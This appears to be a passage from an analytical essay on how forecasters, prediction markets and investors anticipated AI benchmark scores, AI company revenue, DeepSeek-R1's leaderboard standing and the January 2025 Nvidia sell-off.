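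Later and more careful forecasters made the same error. *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario of very fast AI progress published in April 2025, predicted that the best score would rise from 72% to 85% by the middle of that year. It actually reached 74.5%, according to AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*.

### Cybench, OSWorld and RE-Bench

The same reasoning about medians suggests that the later group was closer on Cybench. The combined forecast of 62% was 20 points too low. If the later group's median was above 62%, the earlier group missed by at least 20 points, and the later group missed by at most 20 because no score can exceed 100%. On OSWorld, the later group was closer unless its median was above 85%. On RE-Bench, the combined forecast was almost exactly right, so either group could have been closer.

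o3 had no published score on any of these three tests when people answered. It could only make respondents more optimistic about AI in general, and this helped wherever the crowd was too pessimistic. SWE-bench Verified was the one benchmark where the crowd was already too optimistic.

Forecasts were furthest off on Cybench, partly because the 35% score that respondents saw was already out of date. Many respondents also thought that AI companies would avoid publishing high scores on hacking tasks for fear of attracting scrutiny. But Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 4.5 solved 32 of the 39 tasks the company had managed to set up, which is the 82% in the table.

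The OSWorld and RE-Bench outcomes are less certain than they look. Epoch AI first recorded 66.3% for OSWorld and later raised it to 72.6%, about the same as the 72.4% that computer science students scored. The benchmark's maintainers changed most of its tasks in July 2025, and about a tenth of the tasks depend on live websites, so scores from different months aren't strictly comparable. The RE-Bench score of 1.13 comes from Google's Gemini 3 Pro on only five of the seven tasks, and newer models might have done better. Some respondents had forecast RE-Bench scores above 1.82, the average estimated maximum across the seven tasks.

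### Were the later forecasters better overall?

The leaderboard suggests that forecasts made after o3 were more accurate. People who answered before o3 made up a third of the leaderboard, so if timing made no difference, one would expect about five of them in the top 16 and 14 in the top 41. There were two and eight. These counts follow from the two ranks that the AI Futures Project gives for some of its staff, one among all respondents and one among those who answered at a similar time. The person who came 16th overall was 14th among the later respondents, and the person who came 41st was eighth among the earlier ones.

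This advantage reflects everything the later group knew, including a few more weeks of ordinary news. Respondents who expected human-level AI by 2030 scored about the same as those who expected it later.

Respondents could also give a range that they were 80% sure would contain the answer.

| Question | Share of 80% ranges that contained the outcome |
|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 87% |
| RE-Bench | 87% |
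| OSWorld | 86% |
| FrontierMath | 77% |
| Cybench | 70% |
| AI company revenue | 58% |

Respondents judged their uncertainty fairly well on the benchmarks, but on revenue, 42% of their ranges missed the outcome, about twice as many as should have. All the ranges for one question depend on a single outcome, so small differences between questions are not meaningful.

### Revenue grew faster than anyone expected

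Survey respondents forecast the combined annualised revenue (one month's revenue times 12) of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI at the end of 2025. The median forecast was $16 billion, and the outcome was $30.4 billion.

Roughly $6 billion of the $14 billion miss came from an outdated starting figure. The survey listed the three companies' revenue as $4.7 billion, using a number for OpenAI from August 2024, but Epoch AI estimates that it was about $6.4 billion by December. Respondents expected revenue to grow about 3.4-fold from the figure they saw, and the same growth from $6.4 billion would have put their forecast at about $22 billion. The rest of the miss came from underestimating growth, which was about 4.8-fold in a year.

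Some people may have confused annualised revenue with the total for 2025, but this was probably rare. Of the 33 respondents who explained their forecasts, nine clearly referred to annualised revenue and two to the full-year total. Cotra misread the question this way, but concluded that it hadn't mattered because she had multiplied the starting figure by an expected growth rate.

o3's scores could tell forecasters little about how much customers would pay for AI. They could say even less about public opinion, where the error went the other way. Respondents expected 2% of Americans to name technology as the country's most important problem, and the figure was about 0.6%.

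Survey respondents also forecast whether OpenAI would raise its own ratings of how dangerous its models were. The median forecast was a 30% chance of a "high" rating for help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, and that question resolved Yes. Many respondents had correctly doubted that models would invent new kinds of threat, but had overlooked that a model could also meet the standard by giving novices substantial help.

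### Forecasts for 2026 were too low

Forecasters learned in 2025 that they could expect too much after a big jump, but in 2026 most of them expected too little. The writer Benjamin Todd (2026) scored 18 months of forecasts in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*. He found that the general public and superforecasters, people with an outstanding record of predicting world events, had underestimated progress the most. AI experts underestimated it less, and heads of AI companies slightly overestimated it.

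Todd's forecasts were among the more optimistic, but models still scored far higher on FrontierMath than Todd predicted. In August 2025, Todd joined an expert forecasting panel called LEAP and predicted a best score of 32% by the end of 2026. AI Digest respondents had expected a higher score than that by the end of 2025. Models reached about 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026. On LiveCodeBench Pro, a set of hard programming problems, Todd predicted 23% by the end of 2026, but models had reached 53% by the end of 2025.

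Prices on Manifold were also too low. On 16 December 2024, four days before the o3 announcement, Manifold's *Will an AI achieve &gt;85% performance on the FrontierMath benchmark before 2027?* stood at 29%. It was 33% in September 2025 and 35% on 19 April 2026. Traders had become much more optimistic than this small rise suggests, because the approaching deadline alone would have lowered the price to about 11% by April. Even so, they still thought success was unlikely five months before models reached 94%. They had a good excuse, since 85% was probably out of reach until Epoch AI corrected the problems in June.

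Cotra did better by starting from the faster recent trend. Around the start of 2026, she forecast about 80% on FrontierMath by the end of the year. She also expected AI to solve the hardest problem at the 2026 International Mathematical Olympiad. Her August follow-up, *Hurtling through 2026* (2026), reports that several systems got perfect scores.

Revenue forecasts were too low again. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined $90 billion a year by the end of 2026, but the two companies passed $100 billion in July. Even *AI 2027* forecast only $38 billion for the leading company in September 2026, when Anthropic was at around $65 billion. Todd's median forecast of $225 billion for the leading companies by the end of the year may have been too high.

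Todd gives two reasons for underestimating benchmark progress. In early 2025 it wasn't clear whether the faster progress that began in 2024 would last, so many of Todd's forecasts fell halfway between the old trend and the new one. Todd also hadn't appreciated that a rise from 2% to 4% can represent as much progress as one from 10% to 20%. The two rises are similar in log-odds, at 0.7 and 0.8.

On the same scale, FrontierMath's best score rose by 2.7 with the o3 announcement, by only 0.8 in all of 2025, and by 3.1 in the first nine months of 2026. Changes in who ran the tests and corrections to the problems distort all three figures. Even so, the figures show why forecasts for 2025 were too high if they assumed another o3-sized jump, and why extrapolating from 2025 gave forecasts that were far too low for 2026.

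Forecasts about unsolved mathematics were even further off. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median estimate for when AI would solve a problem on the level of the Millennium Prize Problems, seven questions with a $1 million prize each, was about 2054. Todd later put the chance of this happening by December 2027 at 7%, partly believing that answering hard questions with known answers was very different from finding new ideas. In September 2026, OpenAI announced an AI solution to one of the seven, on the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow.

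## How did betting on the leading AI company respond to DeepSeek-R1?

Polymarket traders gave DeepSeek little chance of taking the lead in AI, even at the height of the excitement about R1. On 30 January 2025, ten days after the release, the price implied about a 5% chance that DeepSeek would have the top model at the end of February. R1 entered in third place on the leaderboard that decided the bet, and DeepSeek never reached first place that year. Because the contracts paid out only for first place on that leaderboard, much of what surprised people about R1 could not affect the result.

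### What did the contracts pay on?

Struct's *Will DeepSeek have the top AI model on February 28* reproduces the rules of the end-of-February market, which are typical. Polymarket would check the Chatbot Arena leaderboard at noon New York time on 28 February. A YES share in a company would pay $1 if its model had the highest Arena score then and nothing otherwise, even if the company had led for the previous four weeks and lost the lead only that morning.

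If companies tied on score, the first in alphabetical order would win, so DeepSeek would win a tie with Google, OpenAI or xAI but lose one with Anthropic. If the leaderboard was offline at noon, the market would not resolve until it was back online.

The rules also required Polymarket to use the leaderboard scores with "style control" turned off. Style control is a statistical adjustment that tries to remove the influence of an answer's length, formatting and tone on voters. Without it, a model could win partly because of how it presented its answers.

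The scores come from a standard model of paired contests. *Chatbot Arena* describes them as Bradley–Terry coefficients, the numbers that best predict which model wins each vote. On the chess-style scale that the leaderboard uses, a model that leads another by d points should win a fraction 1/(1 + 10^(−d/400)) of their contests, leaving ties aside. A 100-point lead means winning about 64% of votes, and a 5-point lead means winning 50.7%. A winning Polymarket share paid $1 in either case.

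### What does first place measure?

First place goes to the model whose answers Arena voters liked best. Chiang and colleagues call their ultimate measure "human satisfaction", which is a reasonable goal for a chatbot but quite different from technical leadership.

A table from 18 May 2025 in *Hunyuan-TurboS* (2025), a paper on a model from the Chinese company Tencent, shows the difference:

| Model | Type | Arena score |
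|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (Google) | Reasoning | 1446 |
| o3 (OpenAI) | Reasoning | 1409 |
| ChatGPT-4o, March version (OpenAI) | Ordinary | 1405 |
| Grok 3 (xAI) | Ordinary | 1399 |
| DeepSeek-V3, March version | Ordinary | 1369 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | Reasoning | 1355 |
| o4-mini (OpenAI) | Reasoning | 1345 |

OpenAI's o3 was 4 points ahead of the company's ordinary chat model, well within the margin of error. An updated version of V3, the model R1 was built on, was 14 points ahead of R1. Anyone judging progress in reasoning from this table would conclude there had been very little.

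Companies could also influence their Arena ranking. Meta tuned one version of its Llama 4 model for the Arena, and the version it released to the public, which lacked this tuning, ranked lower (Willison, 2025, quoting Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta). *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025), an audit of two million Arena contests, found that a few favoured companies could test many variants in private and publish only the best one. This raises a company's expected score even if its variants are equally good, because the highest of several noisy scores is likely to be a lucky one. The audit also found that makers of closed models received much more feedback data than makers of open-weight models, so DeepSeek was probably at a disadvantage.

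The top of the table could also depend on very few votes. *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model* (2025) shows that removing 0.003% of the votes can change the top rankings. It also describes an experiment by Min and colleagues, who found that adding a few hundred rigged votes to 1.7 million could change them too. Bettors had a financial reason to rig votes, but none of these studies reports that a Polymarket trader did.

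Because of these flaws, a price of 5% for DeepSeek did not represent a 5% chance that DeepSeek had the best technology. The contracts were still fair as bets, since a trader who knew that voters liked Google's style, or that Google was good at choosing which variant to submit, was right to include that in the price.

### Prices before R1

On 3 January, Polymarket's market on the leading AI company at the end of the month had Google at 83% and OpenAI at 13%. It had no separate contract for DeepSeek, so a trader who expected a breakthrough from the company had to buy "Other", which stood at 2% and covered every company except Google, OpenAI, xAI, Anthropic and Meta. Mousterou (2025) thought the prices favoured the established American companies, and pointed out that "Other" included Chinese laboratories that would probably lead in future.

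Traders thought Google would probably keep its lead for four weeks, but they were much less certain about the end of the year. A week into January, the year-end market had Google at 36%, OpenAI at 33%, xAI at 12% and Anthropic at 10%, according to Manifold's *What organization will top the LLM leaderboards on LMArena* (2025). This left about 9% for all other companies, including Meta, DeepSeek and Alibaba.

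Neither reading gives a price for DeepSeek alone, but its chance of leading can't have been much above 2% for the end of January or 9% for the end of the year.

### From R1's release to the end of February

| Date in 2025 | Event |
|---|---|
| 20 January | DeepSeek releases R1 |
| 22 January | A new Google model, Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking, joins an older Gemini in first place |
| 23 January | R1 appears on the leaderboard in third place |
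| 27 January | Technology shares fall sharply |
| 30 January | First preserved prices for the end of February: OpenAI 20%, DeepSeek 5% |
| 31 January | The January market closes, and OpenAI releases o3-mini |
| 18 February | xAI's Grok 3 takes first place |
| 28 February | The February market closes, and xAI wins |

R1 had no Arena score for its first three days because the leaderboard needs time to collect votes. It ranked third overall on 23 January, according to RAND Forecasting Initiative's *In the next 12 months, will a Large Language Model built by* (2024), a forecasting question that this ranking settled. A day later, R1 scored 1357 and o1 scored 1352, according to AI Code to Success's *How DeepSeek‑R1 Is Challenging OpenAI’s o1 and Shaping the AI Landscape*. With a 5-point lead, R1 would be expected to win about 507 of every 1,000 votes against o1, so the two were practically level.

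The leaderboard's ranks allow for this uncertainty. A model's rank is one plus the number of models whose scores are higher by more than the margins of error. R1 ranked third, so two models were clearly ahead of it. The chronology in Manifold's market on Google's time at the top shows two Google models sharing first place on 24 January.

With style control on, however, R1 rose from third place to joint first. *DeepSeek-R1* reports that the model shared the top rank on 24 January with o1 and Google's Gemini-Exp-1206. Voters seem to have liked the substance of R1's answers more than their presentation. Had Polymarket used style-controlled ranks that day and settled ties alphabetically by company, DeepSeek would have won, since its name comes before Google and OpenAI.

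R1's effect on the January market is hard to isolate because Google's new model reached the top of the leaderboard two days after DeepSeek released R1 and a day before R1's own score appeared. Any change in Google's price that week could reflect either model, and no price from those days is available.

Google led the leaderboard on 24 January and again on 3 February, so it evidently won the January market. The "Other" contract, which would have paid out if DeepSeek had won, ended at a tenth of a cent. The contract drew 1,020 traders and $291,000 in trading over its lifetime, according to Struct's *Will another model be the top AI model on January 31*.

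### The special DeepSeek contracts

Polymarket soon offered several contracts that named DeepSeek. Two of them counted events from 23 January onward, so Polymarket probably opened them around the day R1 joined the leaderboard. By then traders already knew that R1 had entered in third place. None of these contracts existed before R1's release, so their prices can't show how the release changed traders' expectations.

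| What had to happen for YES to pay | What a tie meant | Volume | Traders |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek first at any time from 23 January to 31 March | Rules don't say | $88,000 | 523 |
| DeepSeek first at any time from 23 January to 30 June | Rules don't say | $90,000 | 451 |
| DeepSeek above every OpenAI model at any time by 28 February | No | $60,000 | 650 |
| DeepSeek above every OpenAI model at any time by 31 May | No | $76,000 | 589 |
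| An o3-mini model above every DeepSeek model at any time by 28 February | No | $50,000 | 274 |
| DeepSeek first at any time in 2025 | Yes | $345,000 | 554 |

The volumes come from Struct. The first five contracts drew $364,000 in total. Struct's *Will Trump mention DeepSeek by Friday* lists $102,000 of volume from only 96 traders, for a contract that opened on the morning of the share sell-off. That is more than any one of the first five contracts drew.

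Two contracts were on whether DeepSeek would take first place at any time before a deadline, one in March and the other in June. Struct shows the last YES trades in the March contract at 0.1 to 0.3 cents and the last NO trades in the June contract at 99.9 cents. Both evidently resolved No. DeepSeek released an updated V3 before both deadlines, but it didn't reach first place and was still 77 points behind Google in May.

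One contract required DeepSeek to rank above every OpenAI model on the leaderboard. R1 was 5 points above o1 when it joined, but 9 points below the ordinary ChatGPT-4o, which had scored 1366 in early December. In the last trades that Struct lists, YES was below 1 cent in the February version of the contract, and NO was at 99 cents or more in the May version.

That second contract expired a few weeks before DeepSeek nearly caught OpenAI. On 25 June, Cherry AI's *Model Leaderboard* (2025) scored DeepSeek's best model at 1424 and OpenAI's at 1428. It ranked them joint third because the 4-point gap was well within the margin of error. Google was 53 points ahead of DeepSeek, so bets on DeepSeek taking first place were still far from winning.

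The "o3-mini above DeepSeek" contract gave OpenAI's new reasoning model four weeks to beat R1. The last YES trades that Struct lists were at 0.1 to 1.1 cents, so o3-mini almost certainly failed. Traders who bought YES because o3-mini scored 32% on FrontierMath misunderstood what the contract measured.

### How high did DeepSeek's price go?

The best evidence of a high price comes from the contract on whether DeepSeek would have the #1 AI model at any time in 2025. Accrue's *Will DeepSeek have a #1 AI model this year* lists the average prices that some traders paid. Three bought NO at averages of 65.0, 73.6 and 80.3 cents, and another bought YES at an average of 21.6 cents. A NO price of 65 cents implies a YES price of about 35 cents, so YES must at some point have traded at between roughly 20 and 35 cents.

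Accrue gives no dates for these purchases. They may be from the last week of January, or from the spring, when DeepSeek released its new V3 and people were waiting for a successor to R1. The recorded positions are tiny or empty, so it isn't clear how much money was bet at those prices.

The full-year contract was the easiest of all to win, because DeepSeek needed only a single day at the top, at any time of the year, and even a tie counted. If DeepSeek had a 2% chance of getting there in each of 11 months, its chance over the whole period would be about 20%, and with a 4% chance each month it would be about 36%. A price of 20 to 35 cents for the whole year would therefore be compatible with a chance of 5% or less for a single date in February, and would not have been a sign of panic.

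The odds on DeepSeek were still too high in hindsight, since the last YES trades in Struct's *Will DeepSeek have a #1 AI model this year* were below 1 cent.

### Why xAI won in February

Polymarket's February market on the top AI model was the main place to bet on DeepSeek in the weeks after R1. Polyguana's archive page for the settled contract, *Will DeepSeek have the top AI model on February 28*, gives DeepSeek's first recorded price as 5%, on 30 January. The Nasdaq index had fallen 3% three days earlier (Lim, 2025, *DeepSeek isn't China's only new AI model*). The archive has only three points on the price curve, and the second is 0.2%, on the day before settlement. DeepSeek's price may have gone above 5% before the first point or between the first two.

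Polyguana lists the volume of DeepSeek's February contract as $703,400, while Struct lists it as $455,000. For xAI's contract in the same market, Polyguana's figure is the lower one, at $1.3 million compared with $2 million in Struct's *Will xAI have the top AI model on February 28*. The two sites evidently count trades differently, so the figures are only roughly reliable. By either count, DeepSeek's contract drew several times as much money as any of the five smaller ones.

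Grok 3 ended DeepSeek's chances of taking the lead when it overtook both of Google's leading models on 18 February. DeepSeek would then have had to pass xAI as well as Google within ten days. xAI had trained Grok 3 on Colossus, which *The AI Arms Race* (Seitz, 2025) calls the largest cluster of AI chips in the world.

The remaining doubt was about OpenAI. Polyguana's *Will OpenAI have the top AI model on February 28* records OpenAI at 20% on 30 January and still at 15.5% on 27 February, the day before settlement. OpenAI released GPT-4.5 on the 27th, and traders evidently thought it might top the leaderboard by noon on the 28th, but it didn't. Orrery's *Will xAI have the top AI model on February 28* shows xAI's price rising by 8 points in the final 24 hours before the market resolved Yes.

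At the end of January, traders in the same market valued a rumoured or brand-new OpenAI model three or four times as highly as everything DeepSeek had just achieved. This was a sensible judgement about the leaderboard, where OpenAI had been first as recently as early December.

### The year-end market

The available record lacks prices from Polymarket's year-end market between January and the final weeks, so the effect of each release on them is unknown. The leaderboard shows what traders were reacting to, and two captures of Manifold's market on the same question show what opinion was by August.

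| | Polymarket, early January | Manifold, 2 August | Manifold, 23 August | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google | 36% | 44% | 45% | Won |
| OpenAI | 33% | 26% | 24% | |
| xAI | 12% | 14% | 14% | |
| Anthropic | 10% | 6% | 5% | |
| DeepSeek | Within the remaining 9% | 4% | 4% | |

The two platforms have different users and rules, so differences of a few points between the January and August columns mean little. The gap between Google and OpenAI grew from 3 points to 18, which is harder to dismiss. The obvious reason is Gemini 2.5 Pro, which was 37 points ahead of o3 in May. By late June, Google's best model was 49 points ahead of OpenAI's.

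xAI's probability hardly differed, even though Grok 3 had taken first place in February. Traders had already expected a strong model in January, when Manifold's question described xAI as a dark horse because of the coming Grok 3. By May, Grok 3 was 47 points behind Gemini 2.5 Pro. With about ten months left after Grok 3's launch, there was plenty of time for a lead to change hands, and it did.

OpenAI released GPT-5 on 7 August. On Manifold, OpenAI's chances were 24% on 23 August, down from 26% three weeks earlier. Traders had probably already allowed for a strong GPT-5 and saw no reason to raise OpenAI's chances further after the release. The market had only 31 traders by then, so one person could also have caused the two-point change.

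Google's lead was narrow at times. In the autumn, LMArena's *Leaderboard Overview* showed Gemini 2.5 Pro at 1451, two Claude models at 1446 and 1445, and OpenAI's GPT-4.5 at 1441, all ranked joint first. It also listed the March version of ChatGPT-4o at 1440, up from 1405 in May. Because an unchanged model's score can shift by dozens of points, models can only be usefully compared by their scores on the same day.

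Google then released Gemini 3 Pro, which topped the leaderboard at the end of both November and December. Polymarket's year-end contract on Google resolved Yes, and those on OpenAI, xAI, Anthropic and DeepSeek resolved No. Google had been the narrow favourite before R1 came out and was still the favourite in August, so R1 didn't change which company bettors favoured.

In that market, traders exchanged $2.1 million on DeepSeek and $4.2 million on Google, but also $4.1 million on Tencent and $8.7 million on Microsoft, according to Polyguana's *Will Tencent have the top AI model on December 31*. Tencent's price was 0.05 cents at every point in the archive. Traders may have been buying NO at 99.9 cents for a small, almost certain profit, or trading with themselves to appear active. Because millions of dollars can change hands at a price nobody disputes, DeepSeek's volume does not prove that many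 people took its chances seriously.

Prices in late 2025 came from a far larger market than the one that reacted to R1. Struct's *Which company has best AI model end of 2025* lists 12,396 traders in the Google contract alone, over six times as many as in xAI's February contract.

### The same question on Manifold and Kalshi

Manifold's year-end question used the overall leaderboard at midnight New York time and allowed joint winners in a tie, whereas Polymarket would have picked one winner alphabetically. In early January, the Manifold question's creator described Google and OpenAI as tied for first, apparently because their ranks were equal, although Google had the higher score. In that situation, a bet on OpenAI could have paid out on Manifold but would have lost on Polymarket.

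Manifold's markets were also small and sometimes carelessly written. Its question on how long Google would stay on top listed a series of dates, each meant to resolve Yes or No separately, but the format allowed only one winning answer. The question's creator had left the site, and in mid-April a moderator finally chose 1 February 2025 as the answer.

In August 2025, Manifold's market *DeepSeek will have the best language model in the world* stood at 5%. It required DeepSeek to lead by a clear margin on 1 February 2026, for example by 90 Arena points. Manifold's year-end market then gave DeepSeek only a 4% chance of leading at all at the end of 2025. A clear lead is much harder than a narrow one, so at least one of these prices was wrong. The first market had 13 traders, and a bet against DeepSeek would have tied up their mana for half a year to gain about 5%.

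Kalshi's contracts name a particular model. According to DeFi Rate's *Google leads the race for November’s best AI model* (2026), a YES bet on one Claude model pays nothing if another Claude model wins. Under these terms, a bet on R1 would have paid nothing if DeepSeek had taken first place with a successor. Kalshi also checks the leaderboard at 10 a.m., two hours before Polymarket, and breaks ties in rank by score, then number of votes, then release date.

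In 3 of the 15 months that DeFi Rate's results cover, from August 2025 to October 2026, every model that Kalshi listed lost while some company won on Polymarket. In October 2026, for example, Polymarket paid out on Google, but none of Kalshi's three listed models came first.

DeFi Rate's table begins too late to show how Kalshi traders reacted to R1, but it does show that Kalshi's market was much smaller than Polymarket's. In December 2025, Kalshi's contracts drew $471,000, against $36.3 million on Polymarket. No Chinese company won in any month from August 2025 to October 2026. On Polymarket, Google won every month through January 2026, Anthropic won the next eight, and Google won again in October.

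### Did traders keep their heads?

On 30 January, shortly after the sell-off in technology shares and with R1 still in the headlines, traders gave DeepSeek a 5% chance of being the leading AI company at the end of February, a quarter of the chance they gave OpenAI. *DeepSeek Panic at the App Store*, a commentary from the day of the sell-off, had already taken a similar view. It called R1 by far the best model at its price, but told people who thought China had taken the lead to calm down, and expected OpenAI, Anthropic and Google to release far better models by the end of the year.

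A NO share on DeepSeek in the February market cost about 95 cents and paid a dollar four weeks later, so traders who bet against the company earned about 5%.

Traders needed little skill to arrive at this calm price. By 30 January, the leaderboard showed two Google models clearly ahead of R1, and DeepSeek had announced nothing that would overtake them. The market would close in four weeks, and other companies were about to release new models. Even a trader who believed that R1 had transformed the industry could therefore have paid no more than 5 cents for YES.

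R1 was surprising for its price, its open weights, the low cost of its final training runs and how soon it followed o1. The payout of a contract on first place depends on none of these, and it is the same for every position below first. DeepSeek's V3 scored 1315 in the May table, 40 points below R1, so R1 had moved the company a long way up the leaderboard, but a bet on DeepSeek to finish first still lost.

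RAND's question shows how much the wording mattered. It used the same leaderboard, but was about whether a model from any Chinese organisation would rank in the top three within a year. Its 88 forecasters had put the chance at 30%, and R1 settled it as Yes on 23 January. A week later, bettors on the February contract for first place gave DeepSeek a 5% chance. The two results are consistent because R1 had reached the top three but not first place.

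By December 2025, Polymarket also ran a version of the monthly market with style control on. Accrue's *Which company has top AI model end of December* lists this version at $2.4 million, and the rules in Accrue's *Which company has the top AI model end of January* describe that setting as the leaderboard's default. If traders had been able to bet on this version in January 2025, they would have had to price a DeepSeek model that was already level with the leaders. Their bets would have been a much better test of whether they were overreacting.

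## Did forecasters and investors come to expect China to catch up?

Forecasters took Chinese models more seriously after R1, but still gave them little chance of overtaking every American company. Investors reacted far more strongly. Nvidia, the leading designer of AI chips, lost $589 billion of market value in one day. The pattern of gains and losses that day suggests investors were more worried about how many chips AI would need than about which country would lead.

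### Questions about countries

Few of the questions open in January 2025 compared countries directly. Most had companies as answer options, including the Good Judgment Open question on which organisation would have the top-ranked model that November.

The RAND question on whether a Chinese model would reach the Arena's top three within a year was an exception. Two Manifold markets used o3 as the standard. *Will a Chinese AI developer announce a model rivaling o3 performance* required a major Chinese developer to match o3's announced score on any one of six benchmarks by February 2025. *Will a Chinese-made AI beat o3's December score on Frontier Math* required a score above 25.2% during 2025, confirmed by Epoch AI.

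A later Metaculus question, *Will a Chinese model have a higher Arena Score than all OpenAI* (2025), opened and closed on 12 March. Polymarket also had a contract on whether a Chinese model would take first place on the Arena at any time in 2025, but Struct lists only its last trades, not its early prices.

| Question | Before R1 | After R1 | How it ended |
|---|---|---|---|
| RAND, top three within a year | 24% (22 November) | 30% (23 January) | Yes |
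| Manifold, matching o3 by February 2025 | 20% (8 January) | 2% (31 January) | 2% two days before closing |
| Manifold, beating o3 on FrontierMath in 2025 | Probably at least 46% (about 18 January) | Probably at least 55%, then 23% (12 July) | 15% with 17 days left |
| Metaculus, above every OpenAI model at the end of March | Not open | 26% (12 March) | No |
| Polymarket, first place at any time in 2025 | No dated price | No dated price | No, last trades at 0.1 cents |

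Before R1's release, the crowd's forecast on the RAND site fell from 28% at the end of October to 24% on 22 November, according to RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Forecasted Questions* (2024), even though DeepSeek had shown an early version of R1 two days earlier. The forecast ended at 30% three days after R1's release, on the day R1's ranking settled the question. That six-point rise is small for two months that also included o3 and DeepSeek-V3. Either most forecasters didn't return to the question in those three days, or they doubted that R1's exam scores would carry over to a ranking based on popularity.

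The first Manifold market fell from 20% to 2% in the month of R1's release. Although R1 was good news for China's position, it hurt anyone holding YES, because DeepSeek's best chance to meet the target before the deadline had failed. A commenter on Manifold noted that R1 fell short on every benchmark for which it had a score, by 16 points on GPQA Diamond, 17 on AIME, 22.5 on SWE-bench Verified and about 700 on Codeforces. But with two days left, the passing of time alone would have lowered the price from 20% to about 2%, so the two prices can't show whether R1 changed anyone's mind.

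R1 may have had a clearer effect on the FrontierMath market. Around 18 January, a trader had an open offer to buy YES at 46%, and after R1 came out someone offered to buy at 55% and 60%. Manifold immediately fills offers to buy above the current price, so the price was probably at least as high as these offers. If it was 55% in late January, time alone would have lowered it to about 33% by 12 July. It was actually 23%, so traders had become more pessimistic. They later regained some confidence, since time alone would have lowered the price to about 3% by mid-December, but it was still 15%. In a comment on Manifold, one trader mentioned a new DeepSeek mathematics model, though another doubted that Epoch AI would test it.

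As early as January, one trader had bet NO because Epoch AI might not trust a Chinese company with its problems. The market's price therefore reflected both the chance that a Chinese model could beat o3's score and the chance that Epoch AI would check it. Two traders who disagreed about the market both thought DeepSeek might already have enough chips to build a model like o3.

Before R1, traders gave Chinese companies little chance of having the best AI at the end of 2025. Three days before its release, the leading Chinese companies in Manifold's *Which AI will be the best at the end of 2025?* were SenseTime at 2% and 01.AI at 1.1%. DeepSeek had no visible probability of its own, though "Other" stood at 3%. In mid-December, the leading Chinese company was Alibaba, at 1%. After R1, traders had come to favor a different Chinese company, but they gave China no better chance of winning than before.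 The December reading came only two weeks before the deadline, so China's chances could have risen and fallen in between.

### DeepSeek's score at the end of 2025

In May 2025, RAND opened two questions on how high DeepSeek and OpenAI would score at the end of the year on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which combines several benchmarks into one number. When the questions opened, DeepSeek's R1 scored 60 (RAND Forecasting Initiative, *What will the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index score for DeepSeek’s highest scoring*, 2025) and OpenAI's o4-mini scored 70 (RAND Forecasting Initiative, *What will the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index score for OpenAI’s highest scoring*, 2025).

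About seven months before the deadline, a forecaster on the RAND Forecasting Initiative site reported that the crowd gave DeepSeek a 20% chance of scoring at least 79 and OpenAI a 38% chance of scoring above 82. The forecaster found this odd because the two companies' best models were almost level by then. Perhaps people expected better new models from OpenAI, or perhaps they avoided the highest and lowest answer ranges just because they were at the ends of the list.

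An administrator later voided both questions, probably because the index changed. Artificial Analysis had already replaced an earlier index in February 2025, cutting o1's score from 90 to 62, and one forecaster had argued that another such change should void the question. The scale has certainly changed since then. In August 2026, Willison reported a score of 53 for DeepSeek's much newer V4 Pro, below R1's 60.

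### Chip export controls

R1 also divided people over whether America should restrict chip sales to China. According to the research firm Rhodium Group, one camp thought R1 had discredited the controls, because a Chinese company had built a competitive model despite them. The other camp pointed out that DeepSeek had trained R1 on Nvidia chips that Chinese companies could no longer legally buy, and wanted the controls to also cover weaker chips such as the H20.

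There are no forecasts showing which camp gained support in January 2025. The closest is RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Will the United States implement new or expanded export controls*, which covered new rules taking effect between May and December 2025. The crowd forecast was 55% on 9 May and 10% in mid-December, according to RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Forecasted Questions* (2025). The final forecast was 5%, and the question resolved No.

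Time alone would have lowered 55% to about 7%, so the 45-point fall may not reflect a change of mind. The wording was also strict, since a rule aimed only at China would not have counted. Policy then moved toward allowing exports. President Trump announced in December 2025 that approved Chinese customers could buy Nvidia's H200 chip. In January 2026, the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) began reviewing H200 export applications case by case.

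### Why did Nvidia fall a week late?

DeepSeek released R1 on Monday 20 January 2025, and Nvidia's shares fell on Monday 27 January. McKenna (2025), in *Nvidia sheds $600 billion in market cap*, reported a 15% drop that morning. The shares closed 16.9% lower, and the $589 billion loss in market value was the largest any company had suffered in a day, according to Opening Bell Daily.

Investors could have known most of the relevant facts before markets reacted. DeepSeek had published V3's low training cost in late December, and R1's weights, prices and scores on 20 January. In *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1*, Taboga (2026) finds that market prices moved mainly between 24 and 27 January, after adoption figures and outside analyses of the model had circulated. By the 27th, DeepSeek's app had overtaken ChatGPT at the top of Apple's US chart, and *Group dynamics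 of engagement with AI topics on Bluesky* (2026) takes that day as the peak of public attention. *The Cross-Section of Stock Returns and AI Exposure* lists the release and the "market recognition" a week later as separate events.

Some of what investors learned that week was new. Outside analyses were better evidence than DeepSeek's own claims, and the app's popularity showed that many Americans would use a Chinese chatbot. But investors also seem to have been slow to notice information that was already public, and then to have acted hastily. One strategist told Opening Bell Daily that people were selling without really knowing how serious the threat was.

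*Wall Street defiant after brutal tech selloff* (Confino, 2025) reported that by Tuesday many on Wall Street thought the fall was overdone. Nvidia rose about 9% that day, a little under half of the 20% rise it needed to recover from its 17% fall. It closed above its pre-crash price again in June 2025. Around the middle of 2026, Polymarket traders gave it a 95% chance of being the world's most valuable company on 30 June, according to Struct.

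The recovery doesn't prove that the fall was a mistake. Investors can rationally sell on bad news and buy later on unrelated good news, and there was plenty of both over the five months. The quick rebound on Tuesday is better evidence of overreaction, since much less had changed overnight, but it is only one case.

### Fewer chips or more?

Investors who sold Nvidia reasoned that if a company could build and run a model like R1 for a fraction of the expected cost, AI companies would need fewer chips than investors had priced into Nvidia's shares. DeepSeek's $5.6 million for V3's final training run looked small beside the estimates that Taboga quotes from Stanford's AI Index: $79 million for GPT-4, $170 million for Meta's Llama 3.1 and $192 million for Google's Gemini Ultra.

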